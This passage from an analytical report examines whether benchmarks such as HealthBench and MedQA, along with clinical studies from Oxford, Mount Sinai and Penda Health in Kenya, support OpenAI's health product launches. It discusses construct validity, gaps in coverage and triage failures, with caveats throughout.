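The argument that evidence led to wider use is strongest for OpenAI's products. HealthBench came out three months before OpenAI promoted GPT-5 for health questions and eight months before ChatGPT Health. OpenAI cited the benchmark at both launches and collected more relevant evidence on ChatGPT Health before opening it to all US adults in July.

It is less clear whether the evidence came first for ChatGPT for Clinicians. Physicians used the product to write the conversations in HealthBench Professional, so OpenAI must have had a working version before the benchmark was finished. The results could still have influenced the release date or led to improvements, but they can't have been the original reason for building the product.

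Heavy use probably contributed to both the products and the tests. Ground News' *Don't worry, ChatGPT can still answer your health questions* reports that about one in six people were using ChatGPT for health guidance every month by November 2025, before any dedicated health product existed. Such heavy use gives a company a commercial reason to build health features and a safety reason to test its answers. It would be unfair to dismiss a benchmark as an excuse just because people were already asking medical questions when it arrived, since OpenAI could hardly have prevented those questions and testing late is much better than not testing at all.

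Heavy use can explain almost any decision after the fact. If OpenAI had added more warnings in 2024, the number of people asking about their health would have been an equally good reason. To show that use drove the changes, OpenAI would need evidence that growth in health questions, or complaints about warnings, came before particular decisions and affected them.

### The records that would settle it

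OpenAI's internal documents could probably answer most of this. For the usage policy, the most useful records would be drafts of the January 2024 and October 2025 versions with the approvers' comments. Comments citing health evaluations would show that the evidence mattered, while comments only about lawsuits, state laws and the merging of documents would suggest that it didn't.

Explaining why disclaimers disappeared would require records from training. Companies often give written guidelines to the people who rate model answers, and a change in what raters were told to reward could explain why disclaimers became less common between GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o. OpenAI may also have compared versions of a model with more and fewer warnings. Such a comparison would be especially informative if it measured whether users later sought care, not only which version they preferred.

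The key document for the products is the launch review for ChatGPT Health. It should show when OpenAI decided to build the product, which test results the reviewers saw, and whether they had agreed beforehand on a score that would delay the release. A product plan that set a launch date before OpenAI commissioned HealthBench would suggest that the decision to launch came before the evidence. If a poor result delayed the release, that would be strong evidence that OpenAI took its tests seriously.

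Some of these records may become public through the lawsuits against OpenAI, since courts can order companies to hand over relevant documents. OpenAI could also publish a short account of the decisions behind each health launch without revealing how its models work.

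## Whether the benchmarks cover the competence that is claimed

Even if OpenAI waited for good scores before every launch, the scores would justify those launches only if the benchmarks had construct validity, meaning that they measured the ability each product depends on. A test can measure one part of medical competence accurately and still leave out the part that a product requires.

### Exam scores checked against hospital records

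Psychologists have worked on this problem since the 1950s because they can't measure depression directly. *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity* (Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues, 2025) proposes testing medical benchmarks with psychologists' methods, using a depression questionnaire as an example. Researchers can compare people's scores on the questionnaire with psychiatrists' diagnoses and check whether the questions cover all the symptoms. A 1982 study found that the questionnaire covered six of the nine official criteria for depression well and two partly, but left out agitation.

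Alaa and colleagues then tried this on MedQA, using records from a large academic medical centre. They classified the correct answer to each question as a drug or a diagnosis, then found ten notes in which doctors had named it under assessment and plan. For the invented question about the 68-year-old who gets dizzy on standing, they would have looked for ten real patients whose doctors had recorded orthostatic hypotension. The models then had to make the same decision from the notes, without a list of options.

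| Model | MedQA | Real cases | Real cases matched to questions it got right |
|---|---|---|---|
| PMY MedLlama | 75% | 36% | 45% |
| GPT-4 | 71% | 28% | 29% |
| JSL MedLlama | 61% | 37% | 49% |
| Chimera Llama | 60% | 45% | 48% |
| Biomerge | 57% | 36% | 49% |
| Llama 3 | 54% | 48% | 56% |
| Orpomed | 49% | 24% | 38% |

If MedQA measured the ability to apply medical knowledge, models with better exam scores should also do better on real cases. Among the 21 possible pairs of these seven models, the model with the higher exam score did better on the real cases in nine pairs, worse in 11, and equally well in one. GPT-4 is hard to compare because it often gave no answer to the real notes, but even without it, the model with the higher exam score did better in only seven pairs and worse in seven.

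In the last column, Orpomed's exam answers do help predict its accuracy on real cases. It was right on 24% of all the real cases but 38% of those matched to exam questions it had answered correctly. If both figures cover the same set of cases, it was right on only about 11% of the others. A wrong exam answer was therefore a good predictor of failure with real patients, although Orpomed also failed on most of the cases matched to correct answers. Alaa and colleagues conclude from this column that a correct exam answer is little guide to accuracy on similar real cases, which is true of GPT-4 but not of Orpomed.

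These models are old, and seven is a small number. One patient can be much harder to diagnose than another with the same diagnosis, and Alaa and colleagues accept that matching on the answer may not be the best method. The real notes contained many more medical details than the exam questions, many of them irrelevant to the decision, so the models may have failed at sorting information rather than at medicine. A chatbot connected to someone's full medical record would have to do the same sorting.

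### One benchmark in 56

Few benchmark developers have run this kind of check. In *Beyond the Leaderboard*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025) scored 56 medical benchmarks from 0 to 2 on each of 46 criteria. A language model collected the evidence and suggested scores, and three researchers made the final decisions. One criterion was whether benchmark scores track performance in real clinical work. For 45% of the benchmarks, the developers didn't address this, and for another 53% they discussed it in theory but had no data. Only one benchmark came with data, which Chen and colleagues describe as preliminary.

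They also found that 89% of the benchmarks had no way to test whether a model copes with small changes to its input, the weakness that showed up when researchers altered exam questions. Their figures aren't always consistent. The share of benchmarks that don't test how a model handles uncertainty is 91% in the main text and 75% in the appendix, though both are clear majorities. The checklist also depends on what developers wrote down, so a good but poorly documented benchmark would score badly.

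HealthBench was one of the 56 and did well. It scored 0.75 out of 1 on the parts of the checklist about design, evaluation methods and validation, compared with 0.62 for CMExam, a set of Chinese medical exam questions, and 0.31 for PubMedQA, which uses questions about biomedical research. Chen and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.70 between models' HealthBench scores and their results on a separate safety test. They tested only three models, so the correlation could easily be due to chance, and they call the analysis exploratory.

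Benchmarks outside medicine have the same problem. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 articles on language-model benchmarks in general, warns that weak links between test tasks and the abilities they are meant to measure lead to poorly supported claims. OpenAI used HealthBench to support products for hundreds of millions of people, so the benchmark should meet a higher standard than a typical research paper, even if its developers could reasonably argue that they did better than most.

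### What the launch claims imply

OpenAI presents ChatGPT as a good place to bring health questions and medical records. This implies that the model has several abilities, and HealthBench covers part of each.

| Implied ability | What HealthBench tests | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Spotting emergencies | Whether a single reply recommends urgent care when needed | Warning signs that the user mentions only when asked |
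| Asking for missing facts | Whether the reply asks a useful question | What the model does with the answer |
| Reading records | Whether the model can explain data included in a message | Finding the relevant entry among years of records |
| Guiding a worried person over several turns | One reply at the end of a fixed conversation | Where the model's own earlier replies would have led |

How well it covers even the middle column depends on the conversations. In *The Validity Gap in Health AI Evaluation*, Rajkomar, Sudarshan and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5.2 to classify the questions in six public collections, including the 3,692 HealthBench conversations in which the user is a member of the public. Two physicians reviewed a sample of the labels and judged 97% of them reasonable. All the researchers work for Apple, which has its own health products.

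The median question in these HealthBench conversations was 16 words long, about the length of "I get dizzy and can't see when I stand up too quickly. What's wrong with me?" Many people do write to chatbots like that, so short questions are realistic. But they leave little room for medical data:

| Type of data in the conversation | Conversations | Share of 3,692 |
|---|---|---|
| Medications | 257 | 7.0% |
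| Lab results | 82 | 2.2% |
| Scans and other imaging | 43 | 1.2% |
| Text copied from a medical record | 17 | 0.5% |
| Readings from a wearable device | 1 | under 0.1% |

OpenAI cited HealthBench in support of ChatGPT Health, whose tasks include explaining lab results and interpreting data from wearables. The benchmark provides modest evidence about lab results and next to none about wearables, which feature in only one conversation. These counts are approximate, since a second model's classification of the data type matched GPT-5.2's only 83% of the time. Rajkomar and colleagues also excluded conversations with clinicians, which probably contain more lab results. Still, no plausible correction would add enough wearable conversations to test that task properly.

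HealthBench covers emergencies better. GPT-5.2 classed 342 of the 3,692 conversations (9.3%) as high-risk, and in 392 the user mainly wanted to know how urgently they needed care. The Apple researchers found very few high-risk questions in the collections of web searches and none in those based on fitness trackers. Someone who wants to know whether a chatbot recognises a heart attack would learn far more from HealthBench.

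About 41% of the HealthBench conversations have more than one turn. These test whether a model takes account of what the user has already said. They can't show whether the model would have found out about the new blood-pressure tablet by itself, because the earlier replies are fixed.

Another way to test how a model responds to new facts is the Script Concordance Test, which medical schools use. Test-takers see a possible diagnosis and then one more finding, and rate how much more or less likely the finding makes the diagnosis. For the dizzy patient, the new finding might be that their blood pressure doesn't change when they stand up. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo, 2026) describes a study in which McCoy and colleagues gave ten models 750 such questions. Even models built for reasoning scored much lower than on multiple-choice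 exams. They tended to adjust the likelihood too much and rarely answered that a finding made no difference. In a long conversation, such a model might drop a correct explanation because of an irrelevant detail.

Coverage of older people is another gap. Only 70 of the conversations, or 1.9%, clearly involved someone aged 65 or over, although older people take more medicines and see doctors more often. Most users in the test don't give their age, which is probably true of real users as well. Children were better represented, with about 10% of the conversations.

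Rajkomar and colleagues say they haven't shown that models are worse at these neglected tasks. A model that explains symptoms well may also be excellent at reading a smartwatch log, but no one can tell from HealthBench whether it is.

### Three conversations about psychosis

Even within a single subject, a benchmark can cover some conditions thinly, as HealthBench does in mental health. *Making Medical AI Benchmarks Clinically Interpretable* (*BMJ Mental Health*, October 2026) reports that 26.8% of HealthBench's 332 mental health conversations concern depression after childbirth, 4.5% suicidal crisis and 0.9% psychosis.

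The 0.9% is only three conversations. If a model gives a harmful reply to one in ten people with psychosis, for example by agreeing that the neighbours are spying on them, it has a 73% chance (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9) of giving no harmful replies in three conversations. Across the 15 or so conversations about suicidal crisis, a model with the same failure rate would still have a 21% chance of giving none.

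The researchers also compared mental health scores with overall scores, using a sample of 500 HealthBench conversations. The mental health score ranged from 3.4 points below the overall score to 4.7 points above it, depending on the system tested. These differences are fairly small, and some may be due to chance. But the mental health score is itself an average in which depression after childbirth counts for almost 30 times as much as psychosis, so the small differences may not mean that the overall score is a decent guide to mental health.

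They recommend that developers publish results for each subject and each type of failure, say what the test contains, and compare the scores with those of human experts. OpenAI's MentalHealthBench, released a month earlier, already partly does this, with roughly 340 emergencies. It came out after all of OpenAI's health launches for the public, so the small number of crisis conversations in HealthBench was a limitation for those launches.

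### How an average hides a dangerous answer

A test can include enough emergencies and still hide the failures in its headline score. Suppose two models answer 1,000 health questions:

| | Typical score | Dangerous replies | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60% on all 1,000 | 0 | 60.0% |
| Model B | 62% on 990 | 10, scoring −40% each | 61.0% |

Model B leads by one point, which is about as large as many of the differences between OpenAI's recent Instant models. Yet it gives a dangerous reply to one person in a hundred. Setting negative scores to zero, as some users of HealthBench do, would increase its lead to 1.4 points.

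Real models were similarly uneven, at least in 2025. Berger and colleagues report that HealthBench scores dropped by a third when only a model's worst reply counted. They describe the models as unreliable at handling emergencies and missing information.

Jiang and colleagues describe a newer but very small 2026 study by Ismail and colleagues, in which clinicians wrote five deliberately difficult scenarios with 184 criteria. The models met 80% to 90% of the simple, low-stakes criteria but only 32% to 42% of those essential to safety. Over half of the essential criteria were not met by any model tested. The study shows that a model can meet most of the simple criteria while missing most of the essential ones, but five hard scenarios can't establish how often this happens in ordinary use.

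HealthBench partly guards against this by giving important criteria up to 10 points. Jiang and colleagues also want safety caps that other points can't offset. Reply C in the earlier example scored 50% although it told the user to stop a blood-pressure tablet before speaking to a doctor. If any reply that gives such advice were capped at, say, 10%, the points for Reply C's good explanation and warning signs could not raise its score above that.

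With a cap, a single mistake by the automatic grader could ruin the score of a good reply. Physicians could check every capped reply, which should be feasible if dangerous replies are rare. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese benchmark of 2,500 cases, instead gives no credit to an answer that meets fewer than 10 of its 30 criteria. This rule deals with answers that leave out most of what matters, so a developer could sensibly use it alongside a cap.

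Publishing a separate score for emergencies would also help, but a model that handled all 482 conversations in HealthBench's emergency theme correctly could still have a true failure rate as high as about one in 160 on similar cases. The uncertainty about real emergencies is larger, because the theme also includes non-emergencies to test for unnecessary alarm.

### Physicians' opinions and clinical guidelines

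A cap depends on somebody's judgement of what is dangerous, and in HealthBench that judgement comes from physicians. Mutisya, Gitau and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Evidence Hierarchies in Medical Language Benchmarks*, object that relying on expert opinion rather than strong clinical evidence could build regional biases and individual doctors' habits into the scores. They propose tying the criteria to clinical practice guidelines, which draw on systematic reviews of research, and giving more weight to advice with better evidence behind it. Ravichandran and colleagues, in their evaluation of Synduct's assistant, say more mildly that the rubrics "may reflect subjective interpretations".

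*GAPS* (2025) adds that HealthBench gives no clear reason why one criterion is worth more than another. The invented rubric for the tablet question has the same problem. It awards 6 points for explaining that the tablet can cause dizziness and 5 for advising the user to contact the prescriber, but another doctor might well reverse those scores.

Mutisya and colleagues didn't test their proposal, as *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) points out, so their paper can't show how often the rubrics and the guidelines conflict. Someone could estimate this by checking a sample of HealthBench's published criteria against current guidelines.

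The worry about individual physicians' habits looks less serious, because differences between physicians explained very little of the variation in their verdicts on HealthBench replies. But that result covers only grading, and the physicians who wrote the criteria may have differed more. It also wouldn't reveal a bias that most of the physicians share.

Regional gaps are harder to dismiss. Mutisya and colleagues point to sparse coverage of neglected tropical diseases and to advice that doesn't match local guidelines. A fever after a week in western Kenya calls for a malaria test, but a doctor in Denmark might not think to include one in a rubric. Only 39 of the 18,707 questions in the six collections that Rajkomar and colleagues studied mentioned malaria, and 25 mentioned tuberculosis. HealthBench probably has the best regional coverage of the six. Its largest theme is global health, and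 18.5% of its conversations with members of the public are in a language other than English. The other five collections are entirely in English.

Guidelines couldn't replace physicians' opinions everywhere, because many criteria cover matters no guideline settles. Borgohain and Mariathas had three language models sort the criteria in HealthBench's Consensus set, and the models classed about 70% as judgements about what a good reply should do rather than as medical facts or procedures. The three models agreed only moderately, so the figure is rough. But a guideline on low blood pressure is unlikely to specify whether a chatbot should ask about new tablets before or after it explains the probable cause.

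*An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) offers a practical compromise. Fourteen clinicians from seven Chinese hospitals linked every criterion that makes a medical claim to at least one source and matched the wording to the strength of the evidence, so that "suggestive of" and "diagnostic of" mean different things. Physicians with a direct conflict of interest could not take part in the final decision on a disputed criterion. OpenAI could add sources to its medical criteria in the same way and leave its criteria about tone and helpfulness unchanged.

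Kaul and Khurshid (2026), in *Medical AI Neglects Real Treatment Outcomes*, argue that even guidelines are the wrong final standard. Guidelines are summaries written by people, and they can hide uncertainty and differences between patients. Kaul and Khurshid want developers to train and test models on what happened to patients after treatment. For the dizzy user, the relevant outcome would be whether people who followed the chatbot's advice fainted less often. HealthBench can't provide that information because most of its patients are fictional.

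### The case for HealthBench

Others were able to find most of these gaps because OpenAI published the HealthBench conversations and rubrics. Apple's researchers could count the wearable readings, and the *BMJ Mental Health* team the conversations about psychosis. A developer that kept its test secret would have avoided this criticism but left the public less informed.

The questions are also much closer to real use than exam questions. A user may write one vague sentence, and the model has to decide whether to answer, ask for more detail or send them to hospital.

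Independent experts welcomed HealthBench when it came out in May 2025. Nigam Shah, the chief data scientist at Stanford Health Care, told Fierce Healthcare that the field needed to move beyond exam-style tests on which models already score near the top, and that HealthBench was "definitely a step in the right direction". He thought grading against physicians' criteria was a very good method. He also thought HealthBench complemented MedHELM, the benchmark his Stanford colleagues had worked on, because HealthBench covers situations outside hospitals and clinics.

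Shah is clearly right in his comparison of HealthBench with exams, but his praise doesn't extend to the claims OpenAI made for ChatGPT Health eight months later. Shah himself called the open data and criteria "a great first step".

Ethan Goh, who directs a Stanford programme on evaluating AI, said many companies were already using language models in healthcare without testing the answers properly, because they were rushing to get a working prototype out. A small company doing this can now test its product for free on 5,000 conversations with physician-written criteria. It will need other tests for wearables and psychosis, but it will probably catch many faults that would otherwise have reached patients.

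## Tests of chatbots with patients, clinicians and emergency cases

A chatbot's advice helps a sick person only if they describe their symptoms well enough to get a good reply, understand the reply and act on it. HealthBench does not test these steps. Researchers have tested some of them with members of the public and with clinicians at work, and others have used written cases to check whether chatbots recognise emergencies.

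### The Oxford study with the public

Andrew Bean of the Oxford Internet Institute and colleagues asked 1,298 people in Britain to imagine being the patient in medical scenarios that doctors had written. In one of the ten scenarios, according to the University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026), a young man gets a severe headache after a night out with friends, and in another, a new mother is constantly out of breath. Participants had to work out what might be wrong and what to do, from treating themselves at home to calling an ambulance.

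The researchers randomly divided the participants into four groups. Three groups each used one language model (GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R+), and the control group used any other help they liked, such as a web search. The researchers also gave the models the full scenarios directly, with no participant in between. heise's *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement?* and The Decoder's *AI’s medical skills are stuck behind a human bottleneck* report these results:

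| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 94.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 alone | 99.2% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ alone | 90.8% | 55.5% |
| People using one of these models | 34.5% at most | about 43% |
| People using other help | 47% | about 43% |

People with a chatbot recognised fewer conditions than people without one, and chose the right action about equally often.

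In the chat logs, the models named at least one relevant condition in 65% to 73% of conversations with participants, compared with about 95% of cases when they were given the full scenario. The participants themselves named one in at most 34.5% of cases, so at least half of the overall drop came after the chatbot had already mentioned a relevant condition. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, and participants had no easy way to tell which to believe.

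The rest of the loss came earlier in the conversations. Command R+ missed a case of gallstones because the participant didn't say where the pain was. GPT-4o treated almost identical symptoms as an emergency in one conversation and as a minor headache in another, which is harder to blame on the participants.

Choosing the right action matters more for safety than naming the condition, and the chatbots did not measurably worsen people's choices. They also had less potential to help with this choice, because the models alone chose the right action only 56.3% of the time on average. Even perfect communication between people and chatbots would have raised people's results by only about 13 percentage points.

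Ute Schmid of the University of Bamberg told heise that the figures for the models alone are somewhat misleading because people with expertise probably wrote the test queries. This is a fair criticism of the 95% figure, but it doesn't affect the comparison between the groups of participants. The Decoder points out that the participants were acting out a script, that the models ran without the instructions they have in a product like ChatGPT, and that none were reasoning models. Unlike an actor, someone who is ill can check where it hurts when a chatbot asks, but may also be frightened or in a hurry.

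### Exam questions and simulated patients as predictors

Bean and colleagues also checked whether the models' scores on MedQA exam questions would have predicted how well people did when using the models. The exam score was higher in 26 of 30 comparisons, presumably one for each model and scenario. In some cases a model scored over 80% on the exam questions while its users scored below 20%.

Simulated patients were not much better predictors. When other language models played the patient, they got better results than the human participants did, and their results didn't reflect how real people behaved. Developers can run thousands of simulated conversations overnight, but these would have given too favourable a picture here. The comparison didn't include HealthBench, which might have been a better predictor.

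The exam scores probably predicted so little partly because the questions supply a patient history that has already been collected. A classic study cited in *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) indicates how much work this skips. Among 80 new outpatients, the diagnosis that doctors reached from the referral letter and the patient's history agreed with the final one in 66 cases.

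### ChatGPT Health and missed emergencies

The first independent test of ChatGPT Health came from the Mount Sinai health system in New York. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) looked for under-triage, which means advising less urgent care than a case needs. They wrote 60 vignettes (short written patient cases) based on 30 scenarios from 21 areas of medicine. Each scenario had one version with only symptoms and history, and another that added findings such as blood tests.

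They varied four details: the patient's race, the patient's sex, whether someone else had commented on the symptoms, and whether the patient faced a barrier to care, such as a lack of insurance. Each detail had two options, so every vignette had 16 variants, for 960 responses overall. The researchers collected the responses through the product's website from 9 to 11 January 2026, within days of its launch. At the time, the product ran on a thinking version of GPT-5 mini. The prompt required ChatGPT Health to choose one of four levels: stay at home, see a doctor within weeks, see one within 24 to 48 hours, or go to the emergency department now.

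ChatGPT Health under-triaged 33 of 64 responses to emergencies, or 51.6%. Each time it recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. This is the source of the headlines that it missed half of emergencies, but the 64 responses came from just two scenarios:

| Emergency | Under-triaged with symptoms only | Under-triaged with test results |
|---|---|---|
| Worsening asthma attack | 15 of 16 | 13 of 16 |
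| Diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood | 0 of 16 | 5 of 16 |

The asthma failures are worrying because ChatGPT Health identified the danger. In one explanation, it described a slightly raised carbon dioxide level as an early sign of poor breathing, then downplayed it because the patient was "still speaking in full sentences".

In a supplementary test of four textbook emergencies (stroke, severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a torn aorta), ChatGPT Health did not under-triage in any of 128 responses. Adding these responses to the main test would lower the under-triage rate from 52% to 17%. Neither rate applies to emergencies in general, because the researchers chose the cases and real emergencies occur in a different mix.

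ChatGPT Health was also too cautious with minor problems. It told 65% of patients who could have stayed at home to see a doctor, although it sent none of them to the emergency department. It did best with cases of intermediate urgency, getting 93% right when the patient needed a doctor within weeks and 77% right when they needed one within two days.

Sumant Ranji, a physician at the University of California, San Francisco, concludes from the Oxford and Mount Sinai studies that models do well with complete, orderly information and may be unsafe without it. In *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, he therefore advises patients not to use public chatbots for diagnosis or triage. In the Mount Sinai study, overall accuracy rose from 55% to 78% when the vignettes included test results. But in the emergency cases, under-triage was slightly more common with the results than without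 them, so missing information can't be the main reason for those failures.

### The effect of a friend's reassurance

In half of the variants, the patient repeated someone else's opinion, such as a friend's view that it was nothing serious. This had a significant effect only in edge cases, where two neighbouring levels of urgency were both reasonable. The recommendation shifted in 32 of 240 responses with such a comment and in 8 of 240 without one.

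The share of shifted responses rose about fourfold, from 3.3% to 13.3%. Ramaswamy and colleagues report this as an odds ratio of 11.7, which is larger because it comes from a statistical model that accounts for differences between vignettes.

The effect is also less alarming than it sounds. The main result combines comments that gave false reassurance with comments that raised false alarms, and only 21 of the 40 shifts were towards less urgent care. In 30 of the 32 shifts that followed a comment, the new recommendation was still medically acceptable. The missed emergencies were clear cases, and the comments had no significant effect in clear cases.

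ChatGPT Health is supposed to show a banner with a crisis line to people who mention suicidal thoughts, but the banner appeared for only 4 of 14 vignettes. For a patient who had thought about an overdose, it appeared in all 16 responses when the vignette described only symptoms, but never when the vignette also listed normal blood tests. Normal blood tests don't make suicide less likely. This failure deserves more attention than it got, because it doesn't depend on anyone's view of how urgent an asthma attack is.

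### OpenAI's reply and a re-run of the test

OpenAI spokesperson Brianna Bower told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the design "does not reflect how health conversations in ChatGPT typically unfold" and gave a misleading picture of real performance. According to Medical Economics' *ChatGPT Health missed half of medical emergencies in first independent safety test* (2026), the company also said it had built the product for conversations in which people answer follow-up questions. It said that access was limited and that it was still improving safety before a wider release.

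Ramaswamy and colleagues accept that forcing a choice between four levels excludes the more hedged advice ChatGPT Health might give in a normal chat. But they expect real users to do worse, because people leave out symptoms. Both sides could be right about some users, but neither has tested its claim.

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, tested the format directly. They ran the 60 vignettes, each in one variant only, through six newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They used the developer interfaces and not ChatGPT Health, which wasn't available in their region. In some runs they kept the original wording, and in others they rewrote the case as a patient might put it, with the same facts. The models answered either with one of the four levels or in free text, which two language models then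 sorted into the levels. On the four emergency vignettes, the format made a large difference:

| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Emergencies under-triaged |
|---|---|---|
| Original | One of four levels | 16.7% |
| Original | Free text | 35.4% |
| Patient's own words | One of four levels | 20.8% |
| Patient's own words | Free text | 50.0% |

The scores were worse with free text, although OpenAI's objection might suggest they would be better. The main reason seems to be how the answers were sorted. All the free-text answers that counted as under-triage advised getting care the same day, and many also told the patient to go to the emergency department if a blood sugar reading was high or the symptoms came back. The scale had no level for "today, or right now if this happens", so these answers were placed in the level for 24 to 48 hours. A patient who followed the advice might well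 have reached hospital in time.

In an earlier version of their paper, Fraile Navarro and colleagues argued that natural conversation restores the models' performance. They based this on cases they had developed themselves, including an asthma case where GPT-5.2 chose the emergency level in only 4 of 25 runs but recommended emergency care in all 25 free-text answers. They withdrew the general claim after the larger re-run suggested the opposite, and now argue that the format can shift the result in either direction.

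The format doesn't explain everything, though. The six newer models chose the emergency department in all 12 runs with the original prompt and the asthma vignette that included test results. ChatGPT Health got 13 of 16 variants of that vignette wrong, including the one used in the re-run. The prompt was the same, so the difference probably lies in the model, and GPT-5 mini was a small one. This is the best evidence in either paper that ChatGPT Health had a real weakness in January 2026 and that better models don't share it.

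The asthma case without test results is more debatable. The newer models under-triaged it in 8 of 12 runs with the original prompt. A clinician who checked a sample of the re-run thought care within a day or two could be appropriate, whereas the three Mount Sinai physicians had classed the case as an emergency. Leaving out both asthma vignettes would reduce ChatGPT Health's failures to 5 of 32, or 16%, but there is no reason to leave them out if the physicians were right.

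OpenAI's July figure of over 99% for emergency referrals is compatible with the Mount Sinai results if most of OpenAI's test cases were like the strokes and allergic reactions. To resolve the dispute over conversations, Fraile Navarro and colleagues propose a test in which the model can ask questions and get scripted answers. In their re-run, about 37% of the free-text answers asked the patient a question, but the model received no reply.

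### Leading questions in *BMJ Open*

Patients also bring false beliefs to chatbots. In a study published in *BMJ Open* in April 2026, Nicholas Tiller of Harbor-UCLA Medical Center and colleagues tested how five chatbots deal with such beliefs. In February 2025, they asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek 50 questions each, divided equally between cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance. Two experts in each subject rated the answers. HealthDay (2026) reports that 49.6% of the answers were problematic, including 19.6% that were highly problematic.

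According to Patient Safety Learning (2026), the researchers designed the questions to push the chatbots towards misinformation or harmful advice. CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time* notes that this may have overestimated how common bad answers are, because most real questions aren't adversarial. The 49.6% figure is therefore not an estimate of how often ChatGPT misleads an ordinary user. It is more relevant to someone who has read that a clinic abroad cures arthritis with stem cells and asks a chatbot which clinic is best.

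The chatbots refused only two of the 250 questions, according to ScienceAlert. Grok had the highest share of problematic answers at 58%, followed by ChatGPT at 52% and Meta AI at 50%. The gap between Grok and ChatGPT is only three answers out of 50, so the ranking means little. The models are nearly two years old, and ChatGPT may do much better on these questions today. Repeating the test would need only 50 questions and ten experts.

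### A safety net for clinicians in Kenya

The best results come from AI Consult, a tool for clinicians that patients don't see. Penda Health uses it in its primary care clinics in Nairobi, where most patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship. The tool uses GPT-4o to read the clinician's notes during the visit. A green light means no concerns, a yellow light means there is advice the clinician can open, and a red light opens a warning the clinician must acknowledge before continuing. The clinician still makes the decision.

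In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) studied 39,849 visits to 15 Penda clinics between January and April 2025. Penda had randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each clinic to get AI Consult, a decision support tool. A panel of 108 physicians rated the notes from 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had used it. Clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors.

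These gains are larger in practice than the percentages suggest, because errors were common. Korom and colleagues calculate that the tool prevented one diagnostic error for every 18 visits and one treatment error for every 14. This implies that about a third of visits without the tool involved a diagnostic error and more than half involved a treatment error. A clinic that already made fewer errors would probably gain less.

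The raters saw only the notes, and AI Consult also alerts clinicians when their notes are incomplete, so some of the improvement may be better record-keeping. The largest reduction, 32%, was in history-taking errors, where it is especially hard to tell whether the clinician forgot to ask or forgot to write the answer down. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients whose clinician had the tool said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. This difference could easily be due to chance.

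OpenAI funded the study, took part in the analysis and employed several of the authors. Blinding the physician raters protects the main result from much of the bias this could cause. OpenAI selected the raters, but they knew nothing about the tool or what the study was testing.

The researchers also had GPT-4.1, the model that grades HealthBench, rate the visits. Its ratings showed larger reductions in errors with the tool than the physicians' ratings did: 22% compared with 13% for treatment errors, and 19% compared with 16% for diagnostic errors.

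These results depended on how Penda introduced the tool as well as on the model. In the first month, clinicians with the tool often ignored its red alerts, even though Penda's reviewers thought the alerts were generally good. Penda then coached the clinicians, appointed colleagues to promote the tool and showed each clinician how their use compared with their peers'. After that, clinicians acted on the alerts more often, and the tool had a greater effect.

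### The randomised trial that followed

A second study in the same clinics started four days after the first ended, this time mainly to test whether patients got better. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult, which again used GPT-4o. They enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 clinics between April and July 2025. The Gates Foundation paid for the trial, according to the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*. The authors included Penda employees but nobody from OpenAI.

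Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the group with the tool and 2.0% in the group without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool. The adjustment matters because the groups were spread unevenly across clinics. One clinic supplied 23% of the patients in the tool group but only 9% of the others. The plausible range for the adjusted result was from 45% lower odds to 8% higher, so the trial didn't establish a benefit for patients.

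The study confirmed that AI Consult improves clinicians' work as rated by experts. Those who reviewed 2,000 visits were more likely to find the diagnosis and the treatment plan appropriate when the clinician had used the tool. Spending on antibiotics was 15 cents lower per patient, while the language model cost 4 cents. Correct use of antibiotics and the treatment of high blood pressure didn't measurably change.

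The experts also rated 1,000 pieces of advice that came with red alerts, judging 92% safe and appropriate and 4% at least somewhat unsafe. Clinicians followed the advice completely in 20% of cases and partly in 57%, and the experts thought most of their decisions about it were unjustified. Like the participants in the Oxford study, the clinicians left much of the good advice unused. The trial had no special incentives to use the tool, which may be one reason its effect was hard to detect. Some clinicians without the tool may also have learned from it during the earlier study.

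In primary care, most patients recover whatever the clinician does, so there was little room for improvement. Bilal Mateen, the trial's senior author, called the findings "reassuring but also sobering". The researchers estimate that a trial might need more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest effect on deaths and hospital stays. A trial of that size would be expensive, but far more people than that ask ChatGPT about health each week.

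The same kind of tool can also give harmful advice. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) describes a safety study in sixteen Kenyan clinics. The model's guidance agreed with local guidelines 99% of the time, but harmful recommendations, most often about medication, still appeared in 7.8% of visits. Clinicians followed them at least partly in 59% of those cases, or nearly 5% of all visits. Follow-up found that no patient came to harm as a result.

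### Tests of models released in 2026

Newer models seem better at recognising emergencies, but they still miss some. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* compared three of them on patients' questions about breathing problems, with 150 responses from each:

| Model | Under-triage overall | Under-triage in 50 high-risk responses |
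|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.5 | 4.7% | 8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 9.3% | 16% |
| Grok 4.1 | 13.3% | 22% |

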